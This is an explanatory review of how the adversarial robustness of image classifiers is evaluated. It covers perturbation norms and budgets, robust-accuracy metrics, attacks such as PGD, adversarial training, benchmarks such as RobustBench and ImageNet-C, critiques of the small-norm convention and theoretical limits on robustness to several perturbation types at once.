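# Perturbation types and metrics in adversarial robustness evaluation

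## What a robustness evaluation consists of

An adversarial robustness evaluation tests how often a model gives a wrong answer when someone deliberately changes its inputs within stated limits. Most of the methods come from work on image classifiers. A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "truck" for a photograph of a truck. A neural network classifier computes a score for every label, rescales the scores to add up to 1, and outputs the label with the highest score. Three collections of test images are common in the literature: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

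Very small changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made an ImageNet classifier mislabel pictures by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which no viewer can see. A change made in order to cause a failure is called a perturbation. The changed input is an adversarial example if the model fails on it although the right answer has not changed. If someone paints a cat over a dog, for example, a classifier that answers "cat" is correct. Researchers seldom check each picture to confirm that the right answer is unchanged. They keep the perturbation small and assume that it is, an assumption that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) state in their guidelines for testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

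Standards bodies use "robustness" more broadly. In *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) trace the common definition to ISO/IEC documents, which define it as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". Nobody can test all circumstances, so the survey separates adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberately crafted inputs, from corruption robustness, which concerns unintended changes such as blur, rain or transmission errors. A tester can measure corruption robustness by sampling. An adversarial evaluation instead searches for failures, because sampling is a poor way to find rare ones. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of turning up a single failure.

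### The threat model

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, because an attacker without limits can always win by replacing the image or rewriting the network's weights. Carlini and colleagues divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, the claim is either impossible to falsify or trivially false.

A threat model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). In malware detection, usually the only goal that matters is getting a malicious program classified as harmless. The results of a targeted attack depend on which label is the target. Carlini and Wagner reported results for a random target label, the easiest target for each image and the hardest. Knowledge is what the attacker can see of the model.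 Capability is which changes the attacker may make and how large they may be. Some papers use "threat model" for capability alone. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines it as the set of all valid inputs within a distance ε of the original.

### Measuring the size of a perturbation

That distance is usually measured with one of four norms. For example, a greyscale image of four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), could be x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90). If an attacker brightens the first pixel by 0.03 and darkens the third by 0.04, the perturbation is δ = (0.03, 0, −0.04, 0), and its size depends on the norm.

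| Norm | What it measures | Calculation for δ | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of changed values | first and third pixel | 2 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.03 + 0.04 | 0.07 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line length | √(0.03² + 0.04²) | 0.05 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | max(0.03, 0.04) | 0.04 |

The ℓ1 and ℓ2 sizes come from one formula, ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with p set to 1 or 2, and ℓ∞ is its limit as p grows. ℓ0 is a count that researchers call a norm by convention. Colour images have three values per pixel. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed once if any of its three values changes, while some other ℓ0 attacks count each value separately.

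The budget ε is the largest perturbation size the attacker may use. Common budgets on CIFAR-10 are 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. The ℓ∞ budget appears in papers as 8, 8/255 or 0.031, depending on how the pixels are scaled. Neither budget is always stricter than the other. The four-pixel perturbation above exceeds the ℓ∞ budget (0.04 against 0.031) but uses only a tenth of the ℓ2 budget. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ budget but gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

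### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

Suppose a test set has n inputs xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, and call the classifier f. Its robust accuracy at budget ε is

RA(ε) = (1/n) × (number of inputs i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every allowed δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε)

An allowed change must also produce a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. Making no change is allowed, so an input that the model already gets wrong counts as a failure, and RA(0) is the ordinary, or "clean", accuracy. Robust accuracy can only fall or stay level as ε grows. A plot of robust accuracy against ε is called a robustness curve.

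Testers can't try every permitted image because there are far too many, so they run an attack, a search procedure that looks for one harmful perturbation. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at or near the original image and computes how changing each pixel would affect the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. It then moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the image back inside the budget if the step went too far, and repeats. The input fails the test if the search finds an image that the model misclassifies. Finding none doesn't prove that the model is robust on that input, because a different search might still find one.

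Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a better search can only lower it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested one CIFAR-10 model at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. The bound can also be far above the true value. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, re-tested an ImageNet defence that kept 75% accuracy under the original style of evaluation, and their attack reduced it to 0%. They note that in ordinary testing, by contrast, error on held-out data is an unbiased estimate of the true error. Measured adversarial error is always biased downwards, by an amount that can't be determined from the result.

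A mathematical proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, where attacks give an upper bound, by showing that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's answer on a given input. The two bounds can be close. For one MNIST classifier trained with such proofs in mind, Croce and Hein cite a verified robust accuracy of at least 93.32% and found 93.96% with their own attacks, so the true figure lies in between. Few models allow this, and Carlini and colleagues add that such proofs cover only the specific inputs they were run on. Occasionally the set of permitted changes is small enough to search completely, as with a grid of small rotations and shifts, and the attack then gives the exact robust accuracy for that grid.

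### Perturbation types, attacks and the attacker's access

A perturbation type is a family of allowed changes, such as small changes to every pixel (ℓ∞), larger changes to a few pixels (ℓ0), or rotations. An attack is a way of searching within one type, but papers often use the word "attack" for both. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) evaluates 16 models against "180 attacks", meaning nine perturbation types at 20 strengths each. AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's test suite, consists of four attacks that all search the same perturbation type at the same strength. The higher count in *MultiRobustBench* is therefore little evidence of a more thorough search.

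Measured robustness depends on the attack as well as on the perturbation type and budget. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) tested an MNIST model, trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations, on ℓ2 perturbations of length up to 2. The model's accuracy was 78.1% under PGD but 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which ignores gradients and uses only the labels the model returns. The model's first layer had learned to act as a threshold that small pixel changes do not cross, and for the black background pixels this left PGD with almost no gradient to follow. Researchers call this gradient masking. Accuracy fell to 11.3% when an input counted as failed if any of the paper's three ℓ2 attacks broke it, because the attacks succeeded on different inputs.

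PGD needs white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients through them. A black-box attacker can do neither. Some black-box attackers can query the model and see its probabilities or only its final label, while others have to craft images on a substitute model and hope that these also fool the target. The attacker's level of access greatly affects the measured accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under white-box PGD, but 64.2% when the attack images came from a separately trained copy and 86.0% when they came from a copy trained only on ordinary images. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker has full knowledge, following the old security principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. They also ask for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs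 for the particular defence. The Boundary Attack result fits this advice, because an attacker with full access is free to ignore the gradients, and if a method that ignores them does better, the gradient-based test was flawed.

### Adversarial training

Most of the models in these evaluations owe their robustness to adversarial training, that is, training on perturbed inputs generated along the way. Mądry and colleagues state it as a problem with two nested parts:

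minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ is the model's parameters and L is the loss. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. In practice, each training step runs a short attack on the current batch of images (seven PGD steps for the CIFAR-10 model), then updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. This lowers clean accuracy. The same network reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

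The method has improved since, but robust models still have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 in ℓ∞ has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model has 99.5% clean accuracy. Part of that difference comes from the network designs. The robust models in this category have clean accuracy 7.6 percentage points lower, on average, than ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design.

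### Scores over several perturbation types

The trainer has to decide in advance which perturbations δ are allowed, and robustness to those may not extend to others. The MNIST model with the masked gradients had 91.1% accuracy against the ℓ∞ perturbations it was trained on, but 12.1% against ℓ1 and 11.3% against ℓ2. Three common metrics combine such results into one number. Average robust accuracy is the mean of the accuracies across perturbation types, and worst-type robust accuracy is the lowest of them. Union robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every type. It can't be computed from the per-type accuracies alone because it depends on which inputs fail under each type.

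Suppose that of 100 inputs, 60 survive type A and 60 survive type B. The average and worst-type figures are both 60%, but the union figure can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. It is 60% if the same 40 inputs fail under both types, and 20% if the failures do not overlap, because 80 inputs then fail under one type or the other. To calculate the union figure, the evaluator has to keep the result for each input.

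For the MNIST model, the average is 38.2%, the worst-type figure 11.3% and the union figure 6.8%. The three figures can also be close together. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 model on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations together, and it scored 65.7% under ℓ∞ and 62.5% under ℓ1. Given those scores, the union figure could have been anywhere from 28.2% to 62.5%. It was 61.1%, so nearly all the inputs that failed under ℓ∞ also failed under ℓ1.

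Papers use "max" for two different measures. Tramèr and Boneh use it for the model's error against an attacker who picks the worst perturbation type separately for each input, which is the union measure. Dai and colleagues use it for the error on the single type that is worst overall. The union measure is the natural one for security, since a real attacker can choose a different type for each input. An average makes sense if the evaluator knows how often each type will occur, and an unweighted average assumes that all types are equally common.

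Training can also target either the worst perturbation for each input or the average over perturbation types. *RAMP* (2024), a paper on robustness to several norms at once, reports that training on the worst perturbation gives good union accuracy but lowers clean accuracy, and that training on the average has the opposite effect. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reported 47.0% union accuracy on CIFAR-10, up from 40.6% for earlier methods, with budgets of 0.03 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1.

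### The evaluator's choices

A figure such as the 75.28% in Bunzel's comparison depends on six choices. The perturbation type is ℓ∞, the budget is 8/255, and the attack is AutoAttack. The attacker has white-box access in three of AutoAttack's four component attacks and uses only the model's output scores in the fourth. The metric is robust accuracy for one perturbation type at one budget, not an average or union over several. The test inputs are CIFAR-10 images, and their number also matters. Tramèr and Boneh used 1,000 test images per model, and at that size a robust accuracy near 50% has a sampling margin of about three percentage points in either direction.

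## What published benchmarks test and report

Most published robustness figures measure small changes to every pixel, yet researchers have attacked image classifiers in many other ways. The main kinds of perturbation are these:

- Dense pixel changes alter every pixel slightly, within an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget.
- Sparse pixel changes alter a few pixels by any amount, within an ℓ0 budget. A one-pixel attack alters a single pixel.
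- Spatial changes move pixels instead of recolouring them, for example by rotating, shifting or slightly bending the picture.
- Colour changes shift hue, saturation or brightness by the same rule across the whole picture.
- Patches cover one region of the picture with a pattern of the attacker's choice. An attacker can also print the pattern and stick it on a real object for a camera to record.
- Perceptually bounded changes can take any form, as long as a similarity score that imitates human vision stays above a threshold.
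- Compositions apply several changes in sequence, such as a rotation, then a colour shift, then small pixel changes, with a budget for each.
- Unrestricted inputs need not stay close to any original. The attacker may generate a new picture, as long as people would still agree on the right label.
- Corruptions such as blur, snow and compression damage the picture without anyone optimising them against the model.

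*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, lists patterned eyeglass frames and textures for 3D objects as further examples of physical attacks. These attacks have to keep working as the light and viewing angle change.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that shifting an image by one pixel looks subtle to a person but is usually a large change in any ℓp norm. For example, shifting a black-and-white checkerboard with one-pixel squares turns every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0, which is the largest possible ℓ∞ change.

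Whether a change counts as an attack or a corruption can also depend on how the tester chooses it. Wang and colleagues report that DIN SPEC 92001-2, a German specification for AI quality, places rotation and translation under corruption robustness. That classification fits when the tester rotates each picture by a random angle, but a tester who tries every angle and keeps the worst one is running an attack.

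### Text, tables, audio and malware

Pixel norms work fairly well for photographs because nearly any small change gives another valid image. In other kinds of data, a small numerical change may produce something meaningless, so researchers limit the attacker with rules about what must stay intact.

Attacks can produce invalid inputs, and this is clearest in tabular data. A record of network traffic might give the protocol as TCP, UDP or ICMP, which a model usually receives as three columns, with a 1 in one column and a 0 in the others. An ℓ∞ attack could turn (1, 0, 0) into (0.97, 0.03, 0.03), which doesn't describe any possible connection. In the master's thesis *Robust Machine Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, Silva (2025) ran several attacks on two network traffic classifiers. Most existing attacks were designed for images, and they did not produce valid or realistic rows. Making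 the rows valid lowered the attacks' success rate. Ignoring validity can therefore make a tabular model look less robust than it is.

Malware authors can change anything in a program as long as it still runs and does its damage. Gilmer and colleagues mention viruses that encrypt their payload and unpack it with randomised routines. Some defence papers limited how many features of a malicious program the attacker may change, but Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that real malware authors would respect such a limit.

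In text, attackers swap words for synonyms or misspell them, but they must preserve the meaning. Spammers have long misspelled telltale words to get past filters. In audio, one attack on speech recognition kept the altered recording 99% similar to the original, while another used sounds that people cannot understand but that devices accept as commands.

### RobustBench

RobustBench ranks published defences by their accuracy on fixed tests. It started with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 because its maintainers considered them "the most studied settings in the literature". By Bunzel's count, its four adversarial leaderboards hold 186 models. Of these, 166 (89%) are on ℓ∞ leaderboards, with 98 for CIFAR-10 and 38 for CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), both at 8/255, and 30 for ImageNet at 4/255. The other 20 are for CIFAR-10 at 0.5 in ℓ2. Each adversarial leaderboard uses a single budget, and RobustBench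 has no leaderboard for ℓ0, ℓ1, spatial changes, colour changes or patches.

Scores from different leaderboards are not comparable. The average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 53.4% in the ℓ∞ ranking and 76.4% in the ℓ2 ranking. Bunzel considers the ℓ2 budget the weaker threat, so the higher average does not mean that the models in that ranking are better.

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% under ℓ∞ perturbations, and the top CIFAR-100 model had 42.66%. All 98 CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024 or earlier.

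The CIFAR-10 table gives each model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest reliable robust accuracy known, which determines its rank. Another attack, which uses an approximate gradient where the true one isn't useful, lowered the robust accuracy of the model at 75.28% in Bunzel's comparison from the AutoAttack result to 73.10%. The model now ranks second.

The AutoAttack score and the best known score are identical for 82 of the 98 models, and they differ by less than half a percentage point for another 12. For the other four, the gaps are 2.2, 3.1, 7.1 and 11.1 points. The model with the 7.1-point gap would rank fifth on its AutoAttack score of 71.28%, but ranks 16th on its best known score of 64.20%. AutoAttack therefore seems to be a good guide for most entries, although identical scores can also mean that nobody has tried a stronger attack on that model. The maintainers welcome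 adaptive attacks, but note that these take a lot of time and cannot be standardised.

### Corruption benchmarks

RobustBench ranks models on corruptions in separate tables. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced the best-known test sets, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. ImageNet-C contains corrupted versions of ImageNet pictures. ImageNet-P contains sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame, and the tester counts how often the model's answer flips between neighbouring frames. CIFAR-10-C is the counterpart of ImageNet-C for CIFAR-10.

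A weakness of fixed test sets is that developers can tune their models to them. In May 2022, RobustBench added a second set of ImageNet corruptions, based on 3D information, partly because existing models might have overfitted to ImageNet-C. That month, its maintainers also removed an unnecessary resizing and cropping step from their ImageNet-C test, and the top two models swapped places.

On CIFAR-10-C, the best models on RobustBench reach 92.78% accuracy, compared with 73.46% for an ordinary model. None of the top 17 entries appears in the ℓ∞ ranking, so readers cannot tell from RobustBench how these models would perform under an ℓ∞ attack.

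Five defended models appear in both rankings, all trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations. Their accuracy is 8.5 to 9.4 points lower on corrupted images than on clean ones, while the ordinary model loses 21.3 points. ℓ∞ training seems to help with corruptions, although these models also differ from the ordinary one in size and training data. Methods designed for corruptions help more. The two best models for corruptions lose only about four points, and their developers used data augmentation, added noise or pruning (removing most of a network's connections).

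The five models rank in the same order by accuracy on corrupted images as by clean accuracy. Their order under ℓ∞ attack is slightly different, because the model with 58.04% robust accuracy does worse on corruptions than the one with 57.81%. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but they are the only ones that can be compared across the two tables.

### Benchmarks with more metrics

RobustBench reports one accuracy figure for each test. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu et al., 2019) used only ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations, but ran 15 attacks on 16 models, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. It included targeted and untargeted attacks, with white-box access and each kind of black-box access. It tested defences under all these conditions, including ones their developers had never claimed to handle.

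They then drew two kinds of curve. To draw the first, the robustness curve, they looked for the smallest perturbation that makes the model fail on each image. Some attacks search for this directly. For attacks that need a budget in advance, the researchers tried larger and smaller budgets until they had narrowed down the smallest one that works. Accuracy at a given budget is the share of images that need a larger perturbation to make the model fail.

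The second curve shows accuracy against the attacker's effort, measured in iterations or queries. If one model's accuracy falls to zero after 10 iterations and another's after 100, a table of final accuracies would show 0% for both, but the curve would show that the second model is harder to attack.

Dong and colleagues found that the ranking of two defences can reverse when the perturbation budget or number of attack iterations changes, so comparing them at a single setting can mislead. Adversarially trained models were the most robust overall, and some of their robustness carried over to conditions they had not been trained for. Defences that add randomness were generally more robust to query-based attacks.

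The benchmark also reports attack success rates. For untargeted attacks, Dong and colleagues count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. If a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly before the attack and 40 after it, the attack success rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%. The model's robust accuracy is 40%, so the two figures do not add up to 100%. For targeted attacks, Dong and colleagues divide by all the images.

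Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, object that RobustBench uses only accuracy, and they propose 23 metrics. Of the six that describe the test images, three measure how visible the perturbations are and three measure how much of the network's internal activity the images trigger. One of the activity metrics divides the range of values that each neuron produced on the training data into 100 sections and computes the share of sections that the test images reach. The other metrics describe the model and include clean and robust accuracy, confidence in right and wrong answers, error on corrupted images and the sensitivity of individual neurons. In the experiments, some defences with high robust accuracy did poorly on other metrics.

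This framework has more metrics, but it covers norm-bounded attacks and corruptions and leaves out most of the other perturbation types listed above. The same researchers recommend testing with ℓ2 attacks and corruptions as well as ℓ∞ attacks.

The same metric name can refer to different quantities. Guo and colleagues' white-box formula for "adversarial accuracy" counts the images the model gets wrong, while their black-box formula counts the images it gets right, so a high value is bad in the first case and good in the second. Silva found similar confusion in a review of 146 articles. Some papers use "fooling rate" for the share of attacks that succeed, and others use it for the average size of the smallest successful perturbation relative to the size of the input.

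*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) reports complete robustness curves for 30 defences in ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, more norms than these benchmarks cover. Defences that ranked high in one norm did not necessarily rank high in the others, and the norm used in training did not determine how broadly robust a model was. Attacks in ℓ∞ came close to their best results with few queries, while attacks in ℓ1 improved the most with more queries, so a test with few queries is more likely to overstate robustness in ℓ1.

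The table shows what these benchmarks cover. Every column except corruptions refers to changes that an attack searches for. "Curve" means a range of budgets, and an empty cell means the benchmark does not test that type of change.

| Benchmark | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ0 | Spatial or colour | Patches or objects | Corruptions | Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench | 8/255 or 4/255 | 0.5 | | | | | yes | accuracy |
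| Dong and colleagues | curve | curve | | | | | | accuracy and attack success rate, by budget and by effort |
| Guo and colleagues, 2021 | yes | yes | in the definition only | | | | yes | 23 metrics |
| *Adversarial Frontiers* | curve | curve | curve | curve | | | | robust accuracy, one summary score per norm |
| ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P | | | | | | | yes | error rate, rate of changed answers |

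Two benchmarks with a different purpose fill some of the empty columns. *MultiRobustBench* includes nine perturbation types, and ImageNet-UA tests models on types they were not trained on.

### What literature counts can show

A count of the whole field by norm and metric is hard to find, but several partial counts show similar patterns. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty recent defence papers used essentially the same test, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it within an ℓp budget. The papers usually reported the error rate under attack, sometimes as the only metric. *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (2023) lists the norms used in 35 papers from 2014 to 2020. ℓ2 and ℓ∞ are common, and ℓ1 is almost absent.

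Silva's review cites 20 computer vision papers as examples of using accuracy as a metric. For attack success rate, it cites seven papers on images, five on text, three on tabular data and two on audio. These are examples, not a full tally, but they fit Silva's observation that most of the work concerns images.

Other perturbation types have received less attention. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) covers 32 studies of one-pixel and other very sparse attacks from 2017 to 2026, and describes their methods as uneven. RobustBench's maintainers estimate that there are more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness as a whole, though the two counts are only loosely comparable because the review applied selection criteria. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) found no earlier systematic review of robustness to corruptions, although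 several reviews of adversarial attacks already existed.

These counts show what researchers have focused on, but not whether the omissions matter, because that depends on how models behave under the untested perturbations. For the two Tramèr and Boneh models described earlier, a count of papers would record testing only in ℓ∞ as the same omission, but such a test would have hidden a severe ℓ1 weakness in the MNIST model and missed little on the CIFAR-10 model.

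### How the small-norm convention arose

Gilmer and colleagues trace the convention to the discovery, by Christian Szegedy and others, that changes too small to notice could make an image classifier fail. It did not begin as a response to a security problem. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy then used the error rate within a fixed distance of each test image as a metric. This was practical because, assuming a small change leaves the right label intact, testers can produce any number of new test images without having to label them. The three meant this as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. Goodfellow is also one of the 2018 critics, so this account of their intentions is first-hand.

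The convention of testing at 8/255 in ℓ∞ gives everyone the same task, which makes a public ranking possible. Even critics of the convention credit clear rules with encouraging much follow-up work. RobustBench's maintainers add that ℓp-robust models have other uses, such as transfer learning (adapting a trained model to a new task) and making a model's decisions easier to interpret.

Computing exact robustness within an ℓp budget is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Testers have to rely on imperfect attacks, and by 2018 later work had shown that 18 proposed defences were less robust than first reported.

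### The argument that it rarely matches a threat

Gilmer and colleagues make a more basic objection, which would hold even if the measurements were perfect. They sort attackers by what the altered input has to preserve, and look for a realistic case of each kind:

- Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to keep the fight watchable, but viewers will put up with obvious cropping.
- A banned visitor who wants to get past a face recognition camera needs a disguise that guards will not find suspicious. It need not resemble the visitor's own face.
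- A spammer has to deliver an advertisement and can design the message from scratch.
- A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone can show it anything at all.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (Gilmer et al., 2018) reports no convincing case in which an attacker starts from a given image and has to make a change that nobody could detect. The most common example in the literature was a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. But an attacker who wants to cause a crash could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which takes no expertise and works on every model.

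Image protection is one use that does call for nearly invisible changes, since people who post photographs presumably want them to look the same afterwards. In their 2025 survey, Guo and colleagues describe perturbations that shield people's photographs from unauthorised face recognition. This reverses the usual roles, because the person who perturbs the image is the defender, and a more robust recognition model would weaken the protection.

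Gilmer and colleagues also argue that solutions to the small-norm problem do not generalise. They illustrate this with two simple attacks on the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The first attack changed background pixels freely but left the digit and a two-pixel margin around it alone. A person can still read the digit, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. The second attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It required no access to the model's weights or training data and took a median of six queries to cause an error.

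This is strong evidence about one model on very simple images, but it does not show that small-norm training never helps with anything else. The results of Dong and colleagues and the corruption scores above suggest that on larger images some robustness carries over, at least to nearby norms and to corruptions that nobody has optimised. Unlike the MNIST experiment, neither of those tests let the attacker make large, deliberate changes.

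The paper also criticises defences for reducing clean accuracy. An attacker can submit unaltered images until the model makes a mistake, and most defences make this easier because they increase the error rate on ordinary images. The paper argues that a defence which increases ordinary test error should be presumed to make a system less secure.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point, and the paper prints his view separately. He argues that the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them, and use them against other models. Small-norm attacks find errors reliably, even though the inputs they produce are a tiny fraction of all possible images. In his view, the right balance between clean and robust accuracy depends on how often an attacker will be present. The paper reproduces one such calculation, in which a defence called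 adversarial logit pairing was preferable to an undefended model only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. A third model was not the best choice at any frequency, although it was more accurate than adversarial logit pairing on clean images and more robust than the undefended model.

Gilmer and colleagues suggest that researchers collect families of transformations that preserve an image's content, train the model without one or more of them, and test it on the held-out families. They expect this to be more reliable than searching for the worst case within a norm, but still limited, since an intelligent attacker may find a transformation outside all the families.

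## Mathematical results on several perturbation types at once

A classifier that resists every ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 may still fail on an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5, because neither budget contains the other. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, which exceeds the ℓ2 budget. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 budget but is about 16 times what the ℓ∞ budget allows.

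The usual term for all the perturbations within a budget is a norm ball, though only the ℓ2 ball is round. The ℓ∞ ball is a cube, and the ℓ1 ball is a diamond whose points lie on the axes. A guarantee for one ball automatically holds for any ball inside it. For an image with d values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d × ‖δ‖∞

On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 ball therefore fits inside the 8/255 cube only if its radius is at most 0.031, and it contains the cube only if its radius is at least 1.74. At the usual radius of 0.5, neither shape contains the other.

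The sets of perturbations allowed under different norms overlap near the original image, so an attack in one norm could stay within the budget of another. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, checked this for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ on ordinary classifiers for four image datasets. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 2 in ℓ1 and 2/255 in ℓ∞, no adversarial example from either attack met the other norm's budget. The same was true for the other three datasets.

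### A setting where no classifier resists both

The geometry leaves open whether a single classifier could resist both types. Tramèr and Boneh prove that in some settings none can. They use an artificial data distribution from earlier work by Dimitris Tsipras and others. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

- x₀ equals y with probability p₀, which is at least 0.5, and −y otherwise.
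- x₁ to x_d are independent of each other given the label. Each follows a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

Suppose d is 10,000 and α is 2, so η is 0.02. Each of the weak features x₁ to x_d is almost useless alone, since its sign matches the label 50.8% of the time. Their sum has a mean of +200 or −200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

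An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η, here 0.04, can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.02 to −0.02, which makes the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class. However, x₀ stays close to +1 or −1. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip x₀ completely, but can change the sum of the weak features by only 2 out of 200. Tsipras and his co-authors called x₀ the robust feature and the others non-robust, which is true under ℓ∞ but reversed under ℓ1.

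The proof compares two attacked inputs. If an ℓ∞ attacker perturbs an input with label +1, x₀ still points to +1 and the weak features point to −1. If an ℓ1 attacker flips x₀ on an input with label −1, the result is the same: x₀ points to +1 and the weak features point to −1. The two kinds of input follow the same distribution but have different right answers, so a classifier that does well on one does equally badly on the other. The same holds with the labels swapped. For these two perturbations,

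accuracy under ℓ∞ + accuracy under ℓ1 = 1

The average and union robust accuracies can therefore be at most 50%, which a classifier that always answers +1 also achieves. This limit applies to every classifier, regardless of its complexity or the amount of data available. It extends to any pair of norms ℓp and ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p below 2, but not to ℓ2, which is its own dual.

The proof requires budgets large enough to reverse the features completely, and a smaller ℓ∞ budget can change the conclusion. Tramèr and Boneh construct a classifier with a union accuracy of at least 65% for an ℓ∞ budget of 1.5η and an ℓ1 budget of 3, when α = 2, p₀ is about 97.7% and there are at least 200 weak features. The classifier uses only the sign of x₀, so an attacker gains nothing by pushing x₀ further once it has changed sign.

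### Attacks that mix two types

Union accuracy assumes that the attacker picks one perturbation type for each input. Tramèr and Boneh's affine attacks instead combine two types, using a fraction β of one type's budget and 1 − β of the other's. Their 65% classifier fails against such an attack. Two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget is η, enough to move the mean of every weak feature to 0. One third of the ℓ1 budget is 1, enough to set x₀ to 0. The input then contains no information about its label, so no classifier can do better than chance. A classifier can therefore classify most inputs correctly under either type at full budget and still fail when an attacker combines the two at reduced budgets.

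If two perturbation types are both norm balls, a mixture of them cannot fool a linear classifier that withstands each type alone. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the features, with fixed weights w, so a perturbation δ changes its score by w·δ. A mixture changes the score by a weighted average of the changes its two parts would cause at full strength, which is never more than the larger of the two.

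Rotations and shifts behave differently, because half of the spatial budget can have more than half of the full budget's effect. Tramèr and Boneh represent a small rotation or shift as a swap that moves x₀ to one of N positions, such as 49 positions for a shift of up to three pixels in each direction. Their proof constructs an input on which a linear classifier has a margin of 1.1 units. The full ℓ∞ budget and the worst swap each remove 1.0, so the classifier is still correct under either one alone. But the worst swap needs only 2/49 of the spatial budget, which leaves 47/49 of the ℓ∞ budget. Together they remove about 1.96 units, so the classifier mislabels the input.

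In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) object that dividing the budget limits the attacker unreasonably. A slightly rotated photograph is still a normal photograph, and a full ℓ∞ perturbation is as hard to see on it as on the original. Their attacker therefore rotates and shifts the image within the full spatial budget and then adds a full ℓ∞ perturbation. In almost the same artificial setting, they prove that no linear classifier can exceed 50% accuracy against this attacker, although one can exceed 99% on unperturbed inputs.

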